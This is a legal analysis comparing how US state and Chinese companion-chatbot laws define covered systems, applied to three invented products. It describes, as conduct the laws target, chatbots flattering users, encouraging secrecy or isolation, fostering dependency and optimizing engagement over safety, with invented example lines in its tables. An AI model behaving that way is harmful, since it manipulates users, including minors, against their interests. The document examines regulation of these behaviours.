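- **"an artificial intelligence system with a natural language interface"**: The law defines artificial intelligence as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Any chatbot built on a language model qualifies. An old-fashioned bot that matches keywords to fixed replies might not.
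- **"provides adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs"**: This phrase concerns what the system actually does, so the definition has a small behavioral element. It excludes very little, because practically every language model writes fluent replies that fit what the user has said.
- **"is capable of meeting a user's social needs"**: The law doesn't define social needs. They could include affection, company or just someone to talk to in the evening. The words "a user" make it hard for an operator to argue that most people use its product for spreadsheets.
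- **"including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features"**: A name, a personality or talk of having feelings would presumably count. It is unclear whether "including by" introduces requirements or only examples. If they are examples, a chatbot could qualify without any of these features.
- **"being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions"**: Saved memories make this easier. But the law does not say what a relationship is, or whether several messages in one sitting are multiple interactions. If the phrase is a requirement and means separate sittings, a chatbot that forgets everything between them may fall outside the law.

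TechNet, a technology industry group, raised some of these problems before the final votes. Its main complaint was that the definition still included general-purpose models. It also asked whether a model that conducts a mock job interview is meeting a social need, and whether one that can draw on earlier queries is sustaining a relationship. The enacted text keeps both phrases TechNet questioned.

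The legislative record also gives some support to a narrower reading. Bennett's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for the California Assembly, contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini" with Replika and Character.AI, which their makers explicitly market as companions. The operator of a general assistant could cite this as evidence that legislators were thinking of other products.

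That argument looks weak, since the contrast depends on marketing and the definition doesn't mention marketing. The analysis also lists ChatGPT among the products that had caused concern, citing the suicide of a Southern California teenager. In a survey it cites of 1,000 ChatGPT users, only a small subset used it as a companion, but they reported greater loneliness and less social contact. If even a few people use ChatGPT for company, its operator will struggle to show that it can't provide it. Eichen and Leong's view that the definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots fits the text better, and the same reasoning seems to apply to most large assistants that retain information about their users.

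The three invented products come out as follows:

| Part of the definition | Product A (general assistant) | Product B (companion app) | Product C (shop bot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with a natural language interface | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive, human-like responses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capable of meeting social needs | Probably, since some users confide in it | Yes | Arguable, depending on how hard a customer tries |
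| Anthropomorphic features | Some, such as a conversational manner | A name and a life story | A name and a cheerful manner |
| Relationship across interactions | Probably, since it saves details about users | Yes | Probably not, unless the shop saves past chats |
| Likely result | Covered | Covered | Not covered, partly because of an exclusion for customer service bots |

SB 243, as California enacted it in 2025, places fairly modest duties on operators of the chatbots it covers. Product A's operator would need a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. At least every three hours, it would have to remind users it knows to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It would have to tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human. Someone injured by a violation can sue for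 actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. For product B, these duties and this liability would fall on the small business that runs the app.

### Connecticut's ban for minors

Connecticut puts the word "capable" to a harsher use. Its SB 5 became law on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*. From January 2027, a company may not provide an AI companion to anyone under 18 if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain things. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) sets out the list:

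- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, disordered eating or illegal drinking and drug use
- offering mental health services, except for clinically tested tools that a licensed professional uses with a patient
- discouraging the user from seeking help from a professional or a suitable adult
- encouraging the user to harm others or break the law
- engaging in romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction
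- putting validation of the user's beliefs or wishes above factual accuracy or the user's safety
- rewarding the user on an unpredictable schedule to keep them engaged for longer
- optimizing engagement in a way that overrides the other prohibitions

Most states with companion laws require operators to take reasonable measures against outputs like these. A company that cuts flattery from one conversation in 100 to one in a million has a strong defense under such a rule. It could still violate Connecticut's law, because its chatbot remains capable of flattery and the company knows it. DLA Piper concludes that the law may function as a ban on providing chatbots to minors in Connecticut, because it is hard to stop a language model from ever producing a certain kind of output. In *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation*, Sidley expects that many companion rules may lead to age checks or significant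 redesigns, including for many general language models.

The words "reasonably foreseeable" narrow the clause. If a security researcher needed a week and an obscure trick to get a romantic reply from product A, its operator could argue that nobody should have expected a teenager to do the same. But the qualifier also gives companies a reason to test less. A company that tests thoroughly and finds one bad conversation in 50,000 has made the capability foreseeable, while a company that hardly tested may be able to say that it didn't know. A court might well decide that the risk was obvious anyway, since sycophancy is a well-known fault in chatbots.

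Law firms disagree about which products count as AI companions under Connecticut's law. DLA Piper, writing shortly before the governor signed the bill, quoted a definition that covers any AI model that communicates in natural language and simulates human conversation. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) describes a narrower definition, close to California's, that covers systems able to sustain relationships across multiple interactions. The difference matters most for chatbots without memory. Product A, which saves details about its users, would probably be a companion under either definition. Law firms also disagree about enforcement. DLA Piper says that users and parents may sue, while Sidley says that only the Attorney General can enforce the law.

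### Are capability definitions too broad?

TechNet argued that general-purpose models are less likely than realistic characters to deceive people, so reminders and reports would add cost without much benefit. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a bill with prohibitions similar to Connecticut's. He wrote that the California bill's prohibitions were so broad that they might effectively ban children from using conversational bots. DLA Piper notes that AB 1064 defined companion chatbots much more narrowly than the Connecticut text the firm had quoted.

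Supporters of a capability test can reply that the ability creates the risk. Only a chatbot that can keep up a relationship can make someone dependent on one, and it may do so however it is advertised. If 100 million people used product A and only 1% of them turned to it for company, that would be a million people, which may be more than product B will ever have. A definition based on marketing would protect B's users but not A's.

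This is a good argument for covering general assistants, but a weaker one for banning them. A capability is necessary for harm, and for some catastrophic risks a single use of it could be enough. But the harms of companionship usually build up over many conversations, so they depend heavily on how often a chatbot flatters, isolates or encourages a user. A company gains nothing under a capability test by making those behaviors rarer. The test also separates products less well as models improve, because nearly any strong language model can play a devoted friend when asked.

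How much a broad reading matters therefore depends largely on the duties that come with coverage. An operator that falls under SB 243 by a broad reading has to maintain a suicide protocol, which seems reasonable for any product that large numbers of distressed people talk to. An operator that falls under Connecticut's clause may have to turn away every user under 18. California's SB 1119 requires risk assessments and audits, a burden somewhere between the two. Most of SB 1119's duties start in July 2027, and misinterpreting "social needs" will then have considerably more serious consequences.

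## Definitions by how a system behaves

California's definition of a companion chatbot turns on what the chatbot could do for a lonely user. New York's lists three things that a companion does. It took effect on November 5, 2025, as section 1700 of the General Business Law. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by:

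- retaining information on earlier interactions or sessions and on the user's preferences, to personalize the interaction and encourage further engagement
- asking emotion-based questions that are unprompted or unsolicited and go further than a direct reply
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user

The definition joins the three behaviors with "and", so a system must do all of them to qualify. The relationship can be platonic, so a chatbot that acts only as a friend can qualify. The law counts as users only people who use the companion "for personal use", so an office worker who drafts memos on an employer's account is probably not a user.

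The resulting duties are light. Operators need a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts and self-harm, according to Counsel Stack's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2026). They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human. According to Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026), this notice is due at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

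### Memory, emotional questions and personal dialogue

Memory is the easiest of the three behaviors to prove. A tester can mention a sick dog on Monday, open a new conversation on Thursday and see whether the chatbot brings up the dog. Often no test is needed, because the operator's documentation shows whether the chatbot remembers past conversations.

The purpose of the memory is harder to establish. An assistant that remembers a programmer's favorite language personalizes its answers, but its operator could say the feature is meant to save typing, not to keep people engaged. Storage alone probably doesn't count, since a log the model never rereads doesn't personalize anything. It is also unclear whether "prior interactions" include earlier messages in the same sitting. If they do, almost every chatbot partly meets this criterion, because it has to reread the conversation to reply. The statute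 lists "interactions" and "user sessions" separately, which gives the broader reading some support.

Evidence of emotional questions has to come from transcripts. If a user asks product A, the general assistant, to move a meeting because of a funeral, a reply that moves the meeting and offers condolences contains no question. If the assistant adds "How are you holding up?", that question probably counts, because it asks about the user's emotions and wasn't needed to move the meeting. But if the user had written that they had been crying all day, the same question would be a natural response, and the operator could call it prompted. If a user told the app to ask about their mood every evening, those questions would be neither unprompted nor unsolicited, although they may well build attachment.

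The law doesn't specify how often a system has to ask such a question to count as a companion. Suppose product A asks one in 0.2% of its 50 million daily conversations, and product B, the companion app, in 40% of its 10,000. B is 200 times as likely to ask in a given conversation, but A asks 100,000 times a day and B only 4,000. A court that looked at the rate would treat B as a companion and A's questions as occasional lapses, but it might worry more about A if it looked at the total number of questions.

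A better measure might be how often the system asks the same person questions, because the questions have to help simulate a sustained relationship. Ten questions to one user over a month suggest a relationship, unlike one question to each of ten users. This measure requires several weeks of records on individual users, which the operator has and outsiders usually don't.

The limb on personal dialogue raises a different difficulty because users choose most of the topics. If someone returns every night to talk about a divorce and the assistant answers each message, it is debatable whether the system or the user has sustained the dialogue. Evidence that the assistant raised the divorce itself, or steered the conversation back to it, would strengthen the case that the system did. The word "personal" is also vague. A divorce is personal, but so arguably are a tax return, a diet and a job application.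 "Ongoing" could describe a single four-hour conversation or five minutes a day for a month.

The three behaviors may also occur with different users. Suppose that 60% of A's 100 million users leave its memory on, 5% get unprompted questions about their feelings and 8% keep up a personal dialogue. If these were unrelated, all three would apply to 0.24% of users, or 240,000 people. They probably are related, since people who talk about their lives give the assistant more to ask about, and the overlap could be as high as 5%, or 5 million people. The words "with a user" suggest that all three behaviors have to occur with the same user, but a court might still accept evidence that the system does each of them with different users.

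### The words "designed to"

Lawyers and researchers usually call New York's definition behavior-based, but the three behaviors come after the words "designed to simulate", so transcripts may not be enough to show that a product is covered. On an objective reading, a product that reliably remembers, asks and keeps the conversation going is designed to do so, whatever its makers intended, and the behavior is evidence of the design. On a subjective reading, someone must have intended to simulate a relationship. A plaintiff would then look for persona prompts, product plans, the company's instructions to people who rated the model's answers, or internal targets for daily use.

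Intent is especially hard to establish with a language model, because the model can generate questions about a divorce without anyone programming it to. The behavior can come from conversations in its training data, or from training that rewards answers users liked. If the company notices the behavior and keeps it because people come back more often, that looks like design, but a company that never noticed has a much better argument that it didn't design the behavior.

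The grammar also leaves some doubt about whose design matters. "Designed" could describe the whole system or only the algorithms inside it, and the model in product B came from a developer that has no part in the app. It seems more sensible to apply the word to the whole system, because features such as saved memories and a persona belong to the app.

An earlier proposal, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), did not use the phrase. The bill, introduced in March 2025, covered systems that use AI "to simulate social human interaction" by remembering users, asking questions, giving advice and conversing about personal well-being. It did not limit the kind of question, so an assistant that asked how many guests were coming to dinner would have met that part of the definition. The enacted text is narrower on both points.

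Readers of the enacted text disagree about which systems it covers. In *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the law firm Manatt calls the definition broad and does not limit it to purpose-built companions. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) find it unclear whether the law applies to ChatGPT, mainly because it excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for tasks such as research and technical assistance. They want courts and regulators to interpret the law as covering general-purpose chatbots, because these were involved in many of the most dramatic cases of harm.

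### The three products under New York's test

| Part of the definition | Product A (general assistant) | Product B (companion app) | Product C (shop bot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to simulate a relationship | Disputable | Yes, given the affectionate training dialogues and the life story | No |
| Retains information to personalize and engage | Probably, since it saves details about users | Yes, if the app stores earlier chats | No, unless the shop saves past chats |
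| Asks unprompted emotional questions | Sometimes, but how often is unknown | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Sustains dialogue on personal matters | With some users | Yes | No, it talks about parcels and returns |
| Likely result | Unclear | Covered | Not covered |

Product B easily meets the test if it has a memory. Fraser and colleagues list memory of personal details among the typical features of companion apps. But if B kept no memory from one day to the next, its developer would have a good argument that it is not a companion, however affectionate its messages were.

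Whether product A meets the definition depends on its emotional questions and on what "designed" means. Its memory and its conversations about divorce partly meet the other two criteria. If the operator's records showed that A almost never asked about feelings unless the user had raised them, A would probably fall outside the definition. Those records would not help the operator much under California's wording, which is based on capability.

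Product C fails every part of the test. Sam, the shop's assistant, keeps no information about customers between visits and asks about order numbers. A determined customer might get Sam to ask a sympathetic question, but that question would be hard to call unprompted.

### Washington and the emotion limb

Washington's legislators started from New York's text and ended up close to California's. As filed on December 31, 2025, *House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2025) used New York's three behaviors with two changes. It omitted "designed to" and covered a system that "simulates" a sustained relationship. It also widened the second behavior to "personal or emotion-based questions", so asking a user about their family would count even if the question wasn't about feelings.

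The bill's test was more purely behavioral. One section exempted underlying general-purpose models unless a company offered, configured or deployed them as companions, or they "behave as an AI companion". Under that last clause, a general assistant could have counted as a companion because of its behavior, even if the company had not decided to offer one.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which passed in March, removes the three behaviors and the section on general-purpose models. It instead defines an AI companion as a system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

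Washington's final wording leaves out California's phrase about meeting social needs. It also requires that a bot be able to sustain a relationship, while California's sentence can be read as giving that ability only as an example of a human-like feature. The main definition does not include unprompted questions about feelings, although some exclusions depend on whether a bot's outputs are likely to elicit emotional responses.

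A definition without the emotion requirement is likely to cover general assistants as well as companions. Many assistants now have a memory, and their users supply the personal topics. Asking about users' feelings uninvited is the behavior that best separates companions from assistants. A law-firm analysis on LexBlog warns that Washington's definition could arguably extend to many common chatbots. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from a privacy professionals' association, says a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty could easily stray into the category. Product C might do so if the garden shop gave Sam a memory and told it to greet returning customers as old friends.

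A pending New York bill also appears to omit the emotion element. BillTrack50's *NY A09317* (2025) summarizes it as covering chatbots designed to simulate interpersonal relationships, including professional and therapeutic ones. That wording keeps the intent element but drops the behaviors, so the bill is closer to a purpose-based definition.

### China's Interim Measures

China's rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which imitate a person, have been in force since July 15, 2026. Their scope depends on emotional interaction, and the drafting history shows that adding one word can change that scope considerably.

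In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for products that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and styles of communication, and that "engage in emotional interaction with humans". Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, pointed out that nearly all public chatbots could fit that description, since most will respond emotionally when a user prompts them to. The draft also put extra duties on "emotional companionship services", which suggested that the main category was wider than companions. But Singer and Sheehan doubted that the regulator would impose such strict rules on every Chinese chatbot. They thought it might instead regulate a type of behavior wherever it appeared, and it would then have to define precisely when an ordinary conversation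 becomes an emotional one.

The final version, issued on April 10, 2026, made two changes to Article 2. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, shows that the emotional interaction must now be sustained. It can consist of care, companionship or support. The article also exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction, so a work assistant that also provides sustained companionship isn't exempt.

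The list doesn't mention general assistants. As written, the Measures would not cover product A while it drafts letters and fixes code, but would cover it if it provides sustained emotional support. The article sets no minimum number of users or duration for that support. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) considers it unlikely that the Measures apply to providers outside China, because the text doesn't mention them, while China's earlier rules on generative AI expressly do.

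China's largest AI companies are, for now, dropping user-built personas and keeping their general assistant features. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Doubao and Qwen, which had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, announced that they would shut down the personas their users had built. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on June 30. This suggests that the companies think an assistant without custom personas falls outside the rules, or at least carries little risk. Regulators may disagree, since users can come to confide in an assistant that has no persona.

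The rules do not define "emotional interaction", and several definitions have been proposed. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, suggested three criteria while the rules were still a draft. As Singer and Sheehan summarize them, the system has an active ability to recognize emotions, the results affect what it says, and it shows a "structured empathetic style". Meeting two of the three would be enough, which is much easier than meeting all three. A product with an even and independent chance of meeting each criterion would meet at least two half the time and all three only one time in eight.

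Hong's criteria could also cover a system because of its safety features. The Measures require providers to recognize users in extreme distress and respond with calming content. A general assistant that voluntarily added a detector for such distress would have active emotion recognition, and the detector would change its replies. Going by the summary, the assistant would then meet two of the three criteria.

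Two legal scholars at Xiamen University, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, look more at the relationship than at the technology. Their article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) calls the phrase in the final Measures abstract and vague. It offers four indicators, not all of which have to be present:

- the interaction continues over many turns with the same user
- the system responds differently to that user because of their history or preferences
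- its emotional responses go further than a particular task needs, for example into comforting the user or maintaining a relationship
- the service mainly exists to build something like a human relationship

The list overlaps considerably with New York's. Dong and Wang would also rewrite Article 2 to cover services with a sustained emotional relationship as a main function or feature. That would keep regulators focused on high-risk products and spare ordinary ones the cost of compliance. But the operator of product A would have a strong argument that the article doesn't cover the product because its main function is work.

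Official standards may eventually settle the question. In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), published two weeks after the rules took effect, the deputy director of a state standards institute said that supporting standards still needed work.

For product A, the texts compare as follows:

| Text | Must the company intend it? | Emotional element | Product A |
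|---|---|---|---|
| New York bill A. 6767 | Not expressly | Talk about well-being, with questions of any kind | Probably covered |
| New York section 1700 | Yes, on one reading | Unprompted questions about emotions | Unclear |
| Washington, as introduced | No | Unprompted personal or emotional questions | More likely than under section 1700 |
| Washington, as enacted | No | None in the main definition | Probably covered |
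| China, draft | No | Any emotional interaction | Probably covered |
| China, final | No | Sustained emotional interaction | Depends on how people use it |

### Why legislators regulate behavior

Behavior-based definitions are attractive because the harm of an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot comes from how the chatbot behaves toward someone over time. Fraser and colleagues argue that dependency and the reinforcement of harmful beliefs tend to emerge gradually from patterns in a relationship, and rarely from a single remark. Such patterns include memory, questions about feelings and continuing personal dialogue.

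New York's three behaviors are signs of a relationship, which is not necessarily harmful. A chatbot that remembers a widower's late wife and asks how he is sleeping may do him good. The list also omits flattery. Dong and Wang cite experimental evidence that agreeable AI replies can affect people's willingness to repair their relationships with others, and a chatbot can be agreeable without remembering anything or asking questions. New York's 2026 law on features unsafe for minors addresses flattery directly. It also lists unprompted emotional questions as a feature, reusing the wording from the list of three behaviors.

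Behavioral definitions also have the advantage of not depending on labels. If a company calls its product a study aid, transcripts will still show whether it acts as a friend. This matters because many people use general assistants in moments of crisis. Fraser and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of activity on its platform involves suicidal thoughts or intent, which for some 800 million users means more than a million conversations a week. New York loses part of this advantage by including design in the definition and marketing in an exclusion, while China's conditional exemptions preserve more of it.

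A behavioral test also has no numerical threshold that better hardware or training methods can make obsolete, and it applies equally to small distilled models and giant ones. However, the listed behaviors can become less distinctive. Memory once did more to set companion apps apart, and the memory criterion excludes fewer products as general assistants adopt the feature. The criterion on emotional questions could also exclude fewer products if assistants start checking in on their users. Legislators would then have to revise the list, though probably less often than they would a compute threshold.

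### The problem of timing

Nobody can observe how a product treats its users until people have used it. The operator of product A therefore has to decide on launch day whether to display New York's notices, before any user has told the assistant about a divorce. Regulators are in a worse position because they may not learn what a product does until after someone has been hurt.

Operators can reduce this uncertainty by testing a product on simulated users before release. A law can also require such testing. Under Article 22 of China's Measures, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and submit a report when it launches an anthropomorphic service or adds related features. A company that is unsure can also comply anyway if the duties are as light as New York's. That would be much harder under a law like Connecticut's.

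An update can also change a product's legal status. Fraser and colleagues recount that OpenAI's GPT-4o model strongly simulated emotion and attachment. The company toned this down, then restored some of the warmth, with stronger safeguards, after users protested. ChatGPT kept its name throughout, but under a strict behavioral test it might have been a companion, stopped being one and become one again.

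Defenders of the approach can reply that the law should follow such changes because the risk to users also changed. This is convincing when a company adds a feature on purpose. Article 22 requires a new assessment in that case, and also when new technology significantly changes a service. But a routine update can unintentionally increase a model's questions about users' feelings, and the company may not notice for weeks. A legislature could reduce this problem by giving operators a short period to comply after a change and by keeping a product covered for some time after it last met the test.

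Companies also complain that they cannot tell in advance what the words mean. Reason Foundation said in its testimony on Washington's bill, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), that the bill's vague definitions and requirements would make compliance "a guessing game". The think tank asked for objective, testable rules tied to concrete product features. The memory criterion in New York's definition comes close, because a product either carries information from one session to the next or it doesn't. For the criterion about emotional questions, a regulator could publish examples and a minimum frequency, but companies could then keep their products just below that minimum.

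Even if everyone understands the emotion criterion, it gives an operator that wants to avoid the law a reason to train its assistant never to ask how someone is, including when a user hints at despair and a question might help. This incentive is weak in New York, but it would be considerably stronger if a state attached Connecticut's restrictions on minors to New York's definition.

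## Rules triggered by particular outputs or acts

A legislature can avoid most disputes about which chatbots are companions by covering nearly every chatbot and listing what none of them may do. New York took this approach in 2026 to protect users under 18. Its 2025 law, section 1700, treats unprompted questions about feelings as one sign that a chatbot is a companion. The 2026 law, S9051B, bans such questions, along with eleven other features.

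Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026. It is chapter 368 of that year's laws, according to the state Senate's bill page as cited in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The bill text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), sets January 1, 2027, as the effective date.

The law defines "companion" very broadly. A "covered AI companion" is any generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This includes companions as section 1700 defines them, but only as one example. The definition doesn't require memory or depend on what the system's makers intended or how they advertise it. Almost any chatbot built on a language model qualifies, but a scripted bot that picks from fixed replies probably doesn't, because it doesn't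 generate its replies.

This largely solves the timing problem of behavioral definitions, because the operator of a general assistant knows on launch day that S9051B applies. The operator still can't be sure that its chatbot will never break the rules.

The ban also affects adults who haven't gone through an age check, who get the same restricted chatbot as children. An operator may offer the listed features only to users whose age it has checked by an approved method and whom it doesn't know to be minors. It can't rely on a user's claim to be an adult, though it can rely on a claim to be a child. The prohibition itself requires the check only as a condition for offering the features, so a company could arguably skip it and give everyone in New York the restricted version, although Gioino (2026), in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, reports that companies must verify ages.

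### The twelve features

The examples in this table are invented.

| What the law bans | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or feels human emotions | "I was sad when you logged off" |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or an authority role | "As your coach, I want you in bed by ten" |
| Personal opinions and emotional appeals, prompted or not | "I think your second essay is better" |
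| Flattery or sycophancy | "You're the smartest person I talk to" |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go further than a direct reply | "Are you feeling lonely?", after a question about algebra |
| Using health information or personal matters that the user shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session | Asking on Tuesday about Monday's stomach ache |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature | "There's a real person typing this" |
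| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, as the attorney general identifies by regulation | Depends on the regulation |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Praise for skipping meals |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or not seeking help | "Let's keep this between us" |
| Optimizing engagement in a way that overrides safety guardrails | Continuing a role-play that a safety filter should have stopped |
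| Sexually explicit material | An explicit role-play |

Few people would defend a chatbot that encourages a child to starve or to keep secrets from their parents. Most of the controversy is about the features that make a chatbot sound like a person. The clause on characters covers fictional ones, so it could apply to a history app in which a pupil interviews Abraham Lincoln, since the chatbot would presumably talk as if it were human. It could apply even though nobody would be deceived, because deception is a separate item on the list.

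The memory clause is unusual because it restricts how a chatbot uses information, regardless of what the chatbot then writes. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, points out that the clause limits the use of sensitive information about a minor's health but doesn't ban storing it. The text also doesn't define a session. Hochul described a broader rule at the signing, saying that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep such information, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

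Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum of how the memory clause could backfire. A child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. The same problem could arise with suicidal thoughts, because the clause has no exception for safety. On its face, it stops a chatbot from taking Monday's messages about self-harm into account on Wednesday.

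### When a single message counts

S9051B applies to design features that generate the listed outputs "at any point" during an interaction, and doesn't require a pattern of them. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it uncertain whether one unexpected output could make an operator liable.

Operators could argue from the word "features" that a single output can't break the rule. A persona prompt with a life story is clearly a design feature, and so is a memory system, but one compliment in a million conversations looks more like an accident than something anyone designed. The attorney general could reply that the model is itself part of the design, and that "at any point" would mean little if a company could excuse every output as an accident. The attorney general's reading seems closer to the text, although a court might hesitate to impose a large penalty for one stray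 sentence.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law doesn't specify what counts as one. Suppose product A, the general assistant, has a million conversations a day with New Yorkers who are under 18 or whose age the operator hasn't checked, and it flatters the user in 0.1% of them. If each of those 1,000 conversations is a violation, the maximum penalty is $25 million a day. If the flattering feature is one violation however often it operates, the maximum is $25,000. If product B, the companion app, has 500 such conversations a day and flatters the user in 40% of them, the maximum on the first reading is $5 million a day, which would quickly bankrupt a small business.

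If regulators count conversations, a company has a reason to make bad behavior rarer, because halving the rate halves the maximum penalty. Such improvements count for much less under Connecticut's ban, which depends on what a chatbot is foreseeably capable of. California's SB 1119 is more lenient than either approach. Brinsa notes that it generally calls for operators to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviors, so a company can defend itself by showing what it did to prevent them, which New York does not comparably allow.

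### Bots that are "unable to respond" off topic

S9051B exempts three kinds of chatbot, if the operator offers them for nothing else:

- bots that handle customer service or describe what a business sells
- bots that improve efficiency or help with research or technical tasks
- bots that a business uses internally or to make its employees more productive

A bot in either of the first two groups must also be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose", but internal business tools don't have to meet this condition. The January version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), did not include the condition and exempted customer service bots whatever else they could discuss. It did not exempt bots for research or technical assistance, however, so the amendments widened the list of exempt purposes but made it harder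 to qualify for an exemption.

The word "unable" adds a capability test to a law that is otherwise about outputs. The persona prompt for product C, the garden shop's assistant Sam, tells it to discuss only the shop's business, but that instruction doesn't make the model unable to discuss anything else. If someone asks Sam for help with a history essay and gets it, the shop has probably lost the exemption.

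A shop could filter messages so that only those about orders and products reach the model. If the filter stops 999 out of 1,000 off-topic requests, Sam can still answer the one that gets through, and a strict court might find that Sam is not "unable" to respond. A tight filter would also turn away legitimate customers. For example, it might classify a question about which bench would suit a grandmother with arthritis as medical, although the customer is asking about stock. Even a polite refusal is literally a response to an off-topic message, though it would be perverse to read the exemption that way.

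The law applies to the three products as follows:

| | Product A (general assistant) | Product B (companion app) | Product C (shop bot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the definition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exempt | No, it answers questions on almost anything | No | Only if it can't respond off topic |
| Features most likely to break the ban | Opinions, praise, memory of personal matters | Human persona, affection, emotional questions, memory | Human-sounding cheerfulness, praise |
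| Likely way to comply | Check ages, or restrict the assistant for everyone else | Admit only users it has confirmed are adults | Block off-topic questions, or make Sam much drier |

Product B has the fewest options because the persona it sells is what breaks the ban. Reminding users that the companion is artificial wouldn't fix this, since the ban covers fictional human characters. The business behind the app is liable as the operator. The January version of the bill also let injured users sue a chatbot's developer, but the enacted law leaves enforcement to the attorney general and applies to operators and the people who control their compliance.

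Product C, the shop's bot, probably falls outside the companion laws, SB 243 and section 1700, but S9051B covers it unless the shop can show that it stays on topic. If S9051B applies, a message from Sam telling a 15-year-old customer "I'm so happy your bench arrived!" might break the law.

### What is flattery?

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Forum's example, again relayed by Brinsa, is a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which could be either encouragement a frightened child needs or prohibited flattery.

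The January version of the bill covered flattery and sycophancy only when a chatbot put them "over the user's safety". Legislators later removed this condition, so the enacted ban applies even if the praise endangers nobody. The January version also presented most of the human-like features as ways of simulating companionship. The enacted text covers each feature whether or not it simulates companionship, so a spelling tutor that flatters its users can break the law.

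Vagueness can be a constitutional problem as well as a practical one. American courts may strike down a law that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or that leaves officials free to enforce it arbitrarily. They generally tolerate more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones, and less in rules that affect speech.

Supporters can reply that consumer law has long banned "deceptive" practices without listing them all, and that the attorney general can clarify the terms through regulations. Flattery also ordinarily means insincere or excessive praise. Telling a student that the second step of a proof is correct isn't flattery if the step is correct. This reading makes the ban much more workable but doesn't settle every case, because sincerity is hard to apply to a language model. A court would have to consider whether the praise was accurate or what purpose it served.

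The ban on opinions is weak for a different reason: a company can comply by changing very little. If a student asks which of two essays is better, a chatbot can replace "I think the second one," which is framed as a personal opinion, with "The second has a clearer argument," and the student gets the same judgment. Removing the first person might make a chatbot seem slightly less like a friend, but that benefit is probably small compared with the effort of policing every sentence.

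### Does the law cover too much?

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York State employers' group, opposed an earlier version of the bill that had the same basic definition. The group argued that the definition covered tutoring and reading apps, accessibility tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants, none of which pose the harms of companion chatbots. It also objected to the lack of an exemption for education. Poorer students who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose the most if companies withdrew those tools.

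Some of the memo's objections no longer apply because legislators dropped two provisions. The earlier version of the bill banned chatbots from using "I" and "me", so a shopping assistant could not have written "I found three options for you". It also let individuals sue for punitive damages. The memo also claimed that the ban on emotional questions would cover "How can I help you today?", but that question isn't about emotions.

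The concern about education is still reasonable. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, expects the enacted law to force companies to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants. A reading tutor that remembers a pupil's dyslexia from last week uses health information from an earlier session. It is unclear whether remembering the pupil's trouble with fractions would also count as using a personal matter.

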